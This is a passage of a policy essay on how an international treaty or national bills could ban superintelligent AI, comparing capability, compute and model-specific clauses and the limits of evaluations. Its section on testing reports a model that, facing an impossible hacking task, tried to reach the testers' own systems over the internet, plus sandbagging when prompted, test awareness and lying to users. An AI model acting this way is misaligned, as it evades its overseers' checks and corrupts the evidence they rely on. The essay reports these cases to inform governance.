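# Banning new AI capabilities and retiring existing models: how an international agreement could define each

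## What does an AI agreement have to specify?

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to keeping companies, laboratories and their own armed forces from building or using certain AI systems. Most proposals date from 2023 or later, and their main target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that people could not control such a system once it existed. They also doubt that any country will hold back alone while its rivals carry on, so they propose a treaty in which each state accepts limits because the others do too.

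No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a live diplomatic proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put forward on 30 November for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A ban on a class of AI systems would go much further than these oversight and disclosure duties, and US support looks doubtful even for the compact. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported in September that President Trump rejects the British push for global AI rules. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that the US would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that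 he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general.

### Four draft texts

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have nonetheless written out what a ban might contain. The oldest of the four texts most relevant here is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. It sets out a complete treaty of fourteen articles as a template for world leaders. It remains a research proposal that no state has signed.

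In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a longer draft of more than fifty pages. MIRI's *Summary* condenses its fifteen articles, which set out a deal between the US and China that other countries would join later. This too is a model text, and no government has adopted it.

The remaining two are bills before national legislatures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). According to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not passed, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early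 January 2027. Casar has named a narrower bill, against AI that designs and builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to Parliament in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator introduced it rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel was due to present the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it.

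The sponsors of both national bills want them to lead to a treaty. The American bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. Section 32 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* goes further and lists what an agreement should contain: a ban on developing, deploying and operating ASI; monitoring and restriction of its precursors; verification, inspection and enforcement; a way for more states to join; and measures to draw in those that stay out. The ban needs the most careful wording, because an AI model passes through several stages and a rule written for one stage may have no effect at the next.

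### The life of a model

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. In pre-training, usually the largest stage of training, software has the model predict the next or missing piece of enormous amounts of text, code or images, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. After weeks or months on thousands of chips, the weights encode general patterns in the data and determine how the model behaves.

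Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that MIRI uses as a unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy one chip for more than thirty years, or ten thousand chips for a little over a day. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

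Post-training is any training after that. A developer may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant or a software agent, and it can add new abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do it, not just the original developer.

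Deployment means putting the model to use. A company may deploy a model only to its own staff, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers without receiving the weights. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Running the model to get an output is called inference. Inference does not change the weights and needs far less hardware than training, though serving millions of customers still requires large data centres.

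For an agreement, the most important fact about a model's weights is that they are a computer file. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with training, each copy works exactly as well as the original, and deleting one leaves the others intact. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers knows where the copies are if its security holds. Nobody knows where all the copies of a popular open-weight model are, and its developer cannot recall them.

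A government can step in at any of these points. MIRI's draft starts earliest, with the supply of chips, and would have states move any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent into monitored facilities. Before a sizeable training run, the developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve. The technical body could then examine the model at intermediate checkpoints and pause the run. Miotti's treaty takes a cruder, emergency approach, in which states would rehearse stopping a run as it crosses the limit and withdrawing API access to a dangerous model already in service. The American bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed. The latest intervention is in ControlAI's bill, under which a British court that convicted a developer of an ASI offence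 would order the forfeiture and destruction of the weights, including every copy and backup.

Early intervention is easier to police than intervention after training, when an agreement has to control a file. A large training run needs a great deal of specialised hardware in one place, and a handful of firms make that hardware. MIRI gives this as its reason for proposing to control AI mainly through chips.

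### An ability, an amount of computation, or a particular model

Drafters can define what they forbid by what a system can do. A capability clause targets the danger directly and applies however the developer built the system. Its weakness is that proving a violation requires an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and nobody can run one until the model exists. Before then, a regulator has only forecasts. Both bills therefore also cover precursor capabilities, which are abilities short of superintelligence that could lead to it, such as breaking into computer systems unaided.

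A compute clause instead forbids training above a stated number of FLOP, regardless of what the model can do. A developer can estimate the figure in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the hardware in the building. But Miotti concedes in the treaty text that the thresholds are "imperfect proxies" for what a model can do, and expects dangerous systems to need less computation as training methods improve. For the same reason, MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would regulate what scientists may work on rather than any model.

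An agreement can also target existing models, by name or by class, and require their holders to close public access, stop running them or destroy the weights. This takes no forecasting, because the models can be examined. The hard part is finding out who holds them and whether those holders have complied. Section 29 of ControlAI's bill includes a similar power over existing systems. The Home Secretary could direct a developer to stop using specified systems for up to six months, and could renew the direction, even if the developer had broken no rule.

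The phrase "banning advanced AI" often blurs the difference between banning new capabilities and retiring existing models, and a rule that covers only one can leave the other unrestricted. If states banned only training above 10^24 FLOP, companies could not start a large new run, but they could keep selling access to models they had already trained, including those far above the limit. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. If states only ordered the destruction of those 30 models, the developers would still have the staff, data and chips to train replacements.

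### How the verb decides

Whether a ban covers existing models depends largely on the word "develop," which refers to the act of building. Under a ban on development, a company that finished its model before entry into force, the date from which an agreement binds its parties, may keep the model and sell access to it. It may not train the model further, because that is also development.

An agreement that bans deploying a model has to specify whether "deploy" means only releasing the model or also keeping it in service. If it means only release, a company could keep running a model it released a year before the ban, but if it also covers keeping the model in service, the company would have to shut it down. ControlAI's draft covers both by making it an offence to deploy or to operate an ASI system, and it counts each day that an offence continues as a new offence.

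A ban on possessing a model's weights has the widest reach. As soon as it takes effect, everyone who has the weights is in breach until they delete them or give them up. For an open-weight model, that can mean thousands of people who downloaded it lawfully. A ban on transferring the weights lets current holders keep them but forbids selling, sending or uploading them. It would do much to contain a model that only one company holds, but very little to contain one that is already public.

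The four texts differ widely on this point.

| Text | Acts it would forbid | Effect on a model that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the compute limit; developing or using human-level AI or ASI | Caught if it is above the limit; below it, human-level systems may be kept but not used |
| MIRI | Training above the compute limits; developing or deploying ASI | Caught if someone trains it further beyond the limits, or if it is ASI |
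| US bill | Developing or deploying ASI; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Caught if it has even one listed trait |
| UK bill | Developing, deploying or operating ASI; work towards automated AI research | Caught in use if it is ASI; holding the weights is no offence in itself |

Two paragraphs of the same article in Miotti's treaty use different verbs, which changes what they prohibit. The paragraph on compute includes possession, so read literally it would have required states to prohibit GPT-4, which was already on the market when Miotti wrote. The paragraph on human-level AI and superintelligence covers only development and use. A laboratory that reached human-level AI below the compute limit could therefore store the weights indefinitely without a breach, provided nobody ran them.

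The American bill is similarly uneven. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. The clause on precursor traits also covers possession and funding, and it applies to deployment inside a company as well as to the public. A critic writing in Reason concluded that this clause would outlaw the leading laboratories' present models, since the sponsors had announced that today's AI can automate research, one of the listed traits. If that reading is right, a laboratory would have to remove the trait or give up the model, because halting its training runs would not be enough to comply. The sponsors do seem to have removal in mind. Their release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a new federal department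 that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Three invented models

Comparing clauses is easier with fixed cases, and three invented models will serve.

Model A belongs to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. The company finished training it before the agreement took effect, using 5 x 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the limit of 10^24 that Miotti and MIRI both set for new training. Model A can do much of the work of AI research.

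A laboratory plans to train Model B from scratch after the agreement takes effect, using 8 x 10^23 FLOP, a fifth below the same limit. Nobody can test its capabilities yet because it has no weights.

Model C is an open-weight model. Its developer trained it with 4 x 10^24 FLOP and published the weights before the agreement, so there are copies on computers in many countries. A user who had no part in the original training now wants to add 2 x 10^23 FLOP of post-training, a twentieth of what the developer used. Whether this counts as a small new run or a continuation of a large old one depends on how the agreement adds up computation.

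## Can an agreement ban AI by what it can do?

A capability clause has to define a dangerous ability in terms that an inspector or a court can apply. The draft texts are all meant to ban superintelligence, but they differ most in how they define it.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

MIRI's treaty text defines a system as superintelligent if its superhuman cognitive performance means that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The text appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

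Nobody can test for that directly, so the next clause creates a presumption. If a developer trains a model without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits on computation, the parties assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector has to show only that an unapproved run was too large, not that the resulting model could kill everyone.

The test in ControlAI's British bill is whether a system could displace human authorities. This is a lower bar, because a system that could take over a government without killing the population would meet it.

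According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the American bill covers a system if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test is close to the MIRI and ControlAI definitions, but the first has no counterpart in them because it does not depend on danger.

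A system might draft contracts, write software, read medical scans and translate better than people do. If its skills extended to most domains, it would be superintelligence under the American bill, even if it acted only on instruction. Under the MIRI and ControlAI definitions, it would count only if it could also overpower people. A system with patchy general knowledge but an exceptional ability to hack and manipulate might meet all three definitions without outperforming people in most domains.

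Governments will want to keep useful AI systems. A treaty that defines banned capabilities by performance would make them give up systems with great commercial value. A definition based on danger would require them to give up less, but it would be much harder to prove that a state had broken the treaty.

### How the American wording changed in September 2026

The definition narrowed between the one-page summary the sponsors published with their announcement on 3 September and the press release they published when they introduced the bill on 23 September.

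| Point | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that could gain the ability | Included if someone could "easily" modify them | Not mentioned |
| Threat to the American state | "overthrowing or undermining" the government | "overthrowing" the government |

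Dropping "match" narrows the ban more than any other change. On 3 September OpenAI also released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people across cognitive tasks. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have permanently banned a product that went on sale the same day. Under the later wording, the ban would cover Astra only if it outdid people in most domains.

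"Most" is also a stricter requirement than "a broad range", but it only makes sense with a list of domains. A regulator could count school subjects, occupations or the tasks in a standard test, and a model might pass on one list and fail on another. Neither the summary nor the release specifies which people the model should be compared with, and beating the average adult at tax law is far easier than beating a tax lawyer.

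The phrase about easy modification would have closed a loophole. Without it, a developer could sell a model that falls just short of the definition and leave customers to make it meet the definition with a little post-training. This is a particular risk with open-weight models such as Model C.

### Precursor traits, the pause and the penalties

Few people think that any present system meets the MIRI definition, so the bill's clause on precursors would do more in practice than its ban on superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill describes a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

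- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift", meaning real extra help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sponsors' summary also says the new federal department would remove any ability to subvert shutdown commands, which may correspond to the sixth trait. Any one trait is enough to trigger the ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system.

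The bill's temporary pause instead depends on computation. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, puts the trigger at 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the same figure for the House version, H.R. 10538. That version counts both integer and floating-point operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year.

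The pause would begin immediately and last until the department had its full staff and had issued its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that had not already been released. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

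Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating these rules. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. In their summary, the sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

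### Would the bill outlaw models already in use?

A critic writing in Reason thinks the bill would cover existing models, because the sponsors' September release states that AI models can hack into computers and automate research, and both abilities are on the bill's list. The critic concedes that how much acceleration counts as "great" is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The critic also objects that the bill imposes penalties for what a system could do, before it has done any harm, and that its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

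The deception trait makes this objection stronger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's own researchers, cites several studies in which current models lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. If the bill means any ability to deceive, it is hard to think of a capable chatbot that would be legal.

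The best reply is that a press release is campaign language and a court would look at the bill. The listed trait is the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research. That can reasonably mean the whole process, and today's models do parts of it under human direction. Casar's statement in the same release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, supports this narrower reading because it says he wants to halt the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

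Supporters can also answer the complaint about harm by pointing out that governments already forbid private possession of nerve agents without waiting for somebody to use them. If an ability could lead to a system that nobody can control, acting after the harm would be too late.

But the reply covers only the word "automate". The trait also includes systems that can "greatly accelerate" research, which a model can do while people remain in charge. Whether the bill covers today's models therefore depends largely on how much they already speed up AI research, and there is now some evidence on that.

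### METR's evidence from Anthropic

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

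Anthropic then let METR's researchers spend about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing employees. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The improvement is measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it.

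Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure deserves little weight, for the reasons METR gave in May when it criticised Anthropic's survey. The benchmark trend is better evidence, but it measures performance on well-specified tasks, and much research work cannot be specified in advance.

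A prosecutor would still struggle to use these findings. They describe how fast a company is moving, while the American clause applies to "a system". Anthropic was using several models during the period, including three unreleased ones trained between July and October 2026, and it has many skilled researchers. The same model might not speed up work very much at a small firm.

However, the findings weaken the sponsors' best defence. If doubling the pace of progress at a leading laboratory counts as "greatly" accelerating research, at least the best internal models have the trait, and the ban covers internal deployment. The critic in Reason has the stronger case on the wording. Supporters could fairly answer that a law meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development should cover the laboratories where this is happening. But they should then say plainly that the law would take existing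 models out of service.

Definitions are likely to matter just as much in the next Congress. In November, an interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) would work. Casar pointed to this bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

### Applying a capability clause, step by step

A regulator begins by turning the agreement's wording into tasks for testing a model. Hacking is relatively easy to test, because testers can see whether the model breaks into a protected computer. Automated research is harder, because the regulator has to decide whether to test the model on sample research problems or to measure the pace of a whole laboratory, as METR did. No direct test of the ability to destroy humanity is acceptable, so testers would have to test related abilities such as hacking, long-term planning and persuasion, and then argue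 about whether these together show that the model could do it.

Tests also become obsolete as models improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that models ace each new benchmark soon after it appears, so researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by measuring how long each task takes a human expert. It combined three sets of tasks, from software chores lasting a few seconds to research problems that need eight hours. Even a good common scale may be a poor measure of practical ability. By 2018 models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work.

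A treaty that names a benchmark will be out of date within a few years, perhaps before enough states have ratified it. Leaving the choice of benchmark to a technical body avoids this, but lets that body decide what the treaty forbids, which states that distrust each other may not accept.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. A model's score depends on the wording of its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and how much testers spend on running it. A short round of post-training on similar problems may raise the score further. If testers do none of this, they learn only what a casual user would see.

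Better elicitation can also reveal hidden abilities in an unchanged model. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It restricts research into the methods developers use to create leading models, but it exempts prompting and other methods that don't change the weights. People could therefore lawfully keep finding better ways to prompt an old model, and a model that passed inspection one year could display a forbidden ability the next.

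METR's figures show how much depends on where a treaty sets the threshold. If it defined "greatly accelerate" as doubling the pace of research, the best estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, would fall just short, though the confidence interval extends well above and below 2. If the threshold were 1.5, the whole interval would be at or above it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would need to show that the true figure is very probably above the threshold, so an accused company would rely on the bottom of the interval. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model could instead refuse whenever the top of the interval is above the threshold.

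**Deciding who judges.** Under the American bill, the new department would decide, with advice from a scientific board, and its decisions would presumably end up in court. An international agreement has no obvious judge. The state under suspicion would want to see the test questions, but its laboratories could then train a model to fail them.

The METR study shows how much control even a willing company has over the evidence. Anthropic invited the researchers in and gave them what they called "unprecedented access", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's report, which prevented METR from publishing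 more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Every laboratory would raise the same, partly valid objection to a treaty inspectorate.

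People who have seen much of the same evidence may also reach different verdicts. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. Both were judging a threshold that Anthropic had written for itself, and a state accused of breaking an agreement would have a much stronger reason to disagree.

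### Why a test cannot prove that an ability is missing

A model that breaks into a secure computer during a test has the ability to do so, even if it later fails, but a failed test shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. Suppose testers run a model 100 times on a hacking task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. That probability stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3%, so the testers cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 3% with 95% confidence. A user who made 1,000 attempts could then expect up to about 30 successes. More runs would lower the limit, to about 0.3% after 1,000 failures in a row, but only for the same task, instructions and tools, and the model might still succeed with a method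 the testers did not try.

Models can also distort their own test results by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes work on hacking, chemistry and biology. When the institute tested how often models cheat, it used an automated monitor to count attempts and treated the count as a lower bound, since the monitor may miss some. In one case the testers had accidentally set a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert, but did no damage and leaked nothing. Cheating like this can make a model look more capable at a task than it is, although this attempt probably revealed more about the model than the task would have.

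Underperformance is more worrying for a ban. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's account of the institute's report, notes that models could sometimes underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, when prompted to. The institute had no evidence at that time of models doing so spontaneously. Prompted sandbagging is still a serious problem for a treaty, because a company that would lose its main product if the model passed a test has a strong incentive to prompt it to fail.

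A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It will not necessarily hide what it can do, but a regulator could not safely assume that it behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and most conclusions drawn from a poor score depend on that assumption.

Tests can miss an ability that a model has, so the effect of a ban depends on who has to prove what. If a prosecutor must prove that a system has a forbidden ability, this weakness protects the developer, and some dangerous models will stay in use. If a developer must satisfy a regulator before release, as the American bill would also require, no test can fully prove that the ability is absent, and the regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept. It could set a safety margin, for example by refusing any model that solves half of the steps in a dangerous task, but it would then refuse some harmless models too.

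### Why nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training

Regulators could apply a capability clause before training began if they could forecast what the planned model would be able to do. Forecasters have had some success with average progress across models. METR's 2025 study fitted a trend line to six years of models, and developers generally expect a model trained with more computation to be better. But a ban on hacking or weapons design requires a forecast of one ability in one model.

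Progress on one ability is a poor guide to progress on another. Second Thoughts notes that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Tests hard enough to challenge the models of several years from now do not exist yet, so there are no scores to forecast.

The link between computation and danger is just as uncertain. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit on computation to leave room for error. They want a halt before AI can automate AI research, because a feedback loop might then produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

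Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration have also missed, even over short periods and when made by people who study it closely. Before its study, METR's own team did not expect a substantial speedup, according to thezvi. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to multiply the pace of research by only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, about six weeks before METR reported. METR's figure was 1.9, though all of these numbers have wide margins of error and do not measure quite the same thing.

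### Models A and B under the capability clauses

Model A already exists, so regulators can test it. It can do much of the work of AI research, but nothing suggests that it could destroy humanity or displace a government, so it falls outside the MIRI and ControlAI definitions of superintelligence. Under ControlAI's bill, the company could keep the weights and continue selling access, although using Model A to automate AI research might be an offence.

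Under the American bill, Model A would count as superintelligence only if it exceeds people in most domains, which would depend on the regulator's list. But it probably has a precursor trait. If a court agreed that it greatly accelerates AI research, the company could not lawfully possess it or sell access to it.

The pause would have the opposite effect on Model A. At 5 x 10^25 FLOP, the model is five times over the threshold, but the pause alone would leave it on sale because it is already released. To keep the model lawfully, the company would have to remove the trait. That usually requires further training, but the pause forbids modifying or fine-tuning the model until the department has its staff and rules. Unless the final law made an exception for safety work, the company might have to give the model up to comply.

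The planned training run for Model B would use 8 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the American trigger, so the pause would not stop it. The precursor clause would stop it only if someone could show in advance that the finished model would have a listed trait.

If an agreement bans models that are excellent at hacking, a developer that discovers this ability in its model already has a forbidden system. Criminal penalties for recklessness, which can cover ignoring a known risk, might make developers more cautious. They might also discourage testing, because a company that never looks for an ability has less to explain in court. A regulator could counter this by requiring tests at intermediate checkpoints and protecting developers who stop and report what they find. Even then, the first warning would come only after much of the training was complete, when the developer already had weights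 that it could copy.

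## Can an agreement ban AI by the computation used to train it?

A limit on training computation avoids the timing problem because an inspector can apply it before the model exists. Scher and colleagues chose computation for that reason, although they would prefer to limit training by the finished system's abilities. Computing operations are also fairly easy to define and count, and in mid-2025 the most capable models still tended to come from the largest training runs.

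A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a verbal one. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they did not have to argue over what counts as a large test. Unlike a nuclear explosion, the computation used to train a model is not harmful in itself, so a compute limit works only to the extent that the size of a training run predicts how dangerous the resulting model is.

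### Counting the operations

The simplest estimate of training computation multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of time the chip is busy and the length of the run. MIRI's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, perform about 1.6 x 10^16 FLOP a second. At that speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

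Real chips are idle some of the time. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume that the chips are idle half the time and use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed. With 16-bit arithmetic and the same idle time, the cluster would need about 15 days and four years.

An inspector can check the hardware estimate against the model's design. Training a standard text model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 1.3 trillion tokens needs about 8 x 10^23 FLOP, the amount planned for Model B. If the chips performed twice that many operations, the developer would need to explain the difference.

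**Number format.** Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and developers now do much of their training with them. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so his treaty, read literally, would not count a 16-bit run. It would be sensible for inspectors to convert by length, treating two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. Miotti's limit of 10^24 would then allow 2 x 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 4 x 10^24 in 8-bit.

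MIRI's draft sets the same numerical limit but counts operations more strictly. It counts a training run's operations both as performed and as converted to 16-bit operations, then uses the higher total. A developer therefore can't fit more operations under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and each 32-bit operation counts as two.

Large training runs sometimes fail, and developers start again. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, including large-scale searches for good settings. An abandoned run fits that definition, but the limit applies to each run separately, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding the computation used in an abandoned run to that of its replacement. If a developer uses 4 x 10^23 FLOP, finds a fault and starts again with 8 x 10^23, it has used 1.2 x 10^24 in total, but neither run exceeds the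 limit.

Counting the computation from every attempt would penalize a developer for a hardware fault, but ignoring earlier attempts would let a developer train many models just under the limit and keep the best. A workable rule might count an earlier run only if the new one starts from its weights or relies on its results, though an inspector would find it hard to prove that a run relied on earlier results.

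Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text or code that another model has produced. Producing it is inference, which doesn't change any weights, so it seems to fall outside MIRI's definition of training however much computation it takes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts as part of the process that adjusts its weights, so that computation probably does count. A developer near the limit would therefore have a reason to generate examples beforehand with a different model.

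Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from ordinary data. MIRI's definition counts only the student's training. A modest extension would also count the computation used to generate the teacher's examples. If an agreement counted the teacher's original training as well, almost any student of a leading model would be over the limit before its own training began.

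The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes the broader approach. Under its recitals, the total includes computation used before release for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Miotti's treaty may also be broad, because its limit is based on the computation required to develop a system, and Miotti defines computation to include validating and running models.

**Post-training.** MIRI's draft treats post-training as a separate run with a smaller cap of 10^23 FLOP, meant mainly for models that predate the agreement. A new model could therefore use most of its 10^24 FLOP training cap in pre-training and still get some post-training. The draft does not clearly stop a developer from splitting post-training into several runs, each under 10^23 FLOP. A cap on each model's cumulative total would prevent this.

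### Where the drafts put their limits

The thresholds in the main drafts and laws range from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a factor of 100,000, because they trigger very different duties. The highest is in an American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal testing programme rather than a ban.

| Threshold | Where | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
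| 10^21 | Miotti | Developers must follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits |
| 10^22 | MIRI | Developers must report the run and get approval first |
| 10^24 | Miotti and MIRI | Prohibited |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings testing and reporting duties |
| 10^25 | US bill of 2026 | Pause, then federal approval |
| 10^26 | US bill of 2025 | Federal testing programme |

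Miotti's lower threshold would affect many people. A single H100 running at full capacity passes 10^21 FLOP, measured in 16-bit operations, in under twelve days, so a university group with a few chips would have to prepare risk assessments. MIRI set its monitoring threshold ten times higher partly so that hobbyists would not accidentally cross it. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

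The prohibition starts slightly below the training computation of the leading models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP. The gap is meant as a buffer against better training methods. The EU can set its threshold ten times higher because its law uses the threshold to identify models that need closer oversight, not to ban them.

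For training runs between MIRI's two thresholds, developers may use only methods that the international technical body has approved. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each of these runs, so either government could veto its rival's runs indefinitely, including harmless ones.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient. An international agency reviews the training run, and the developer may go ahead if the agency has not replied after 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, although a state can appeal against excessive delay. Under this version, a slow or understaffed agency would be less likely to block training by accident, but a dangerous run could also go ahead without being reviewed.

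Both versions allow exceptions. The technical body or agency could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto or vote by the states in charge.

### When a run counts as an attempt at superintelligence

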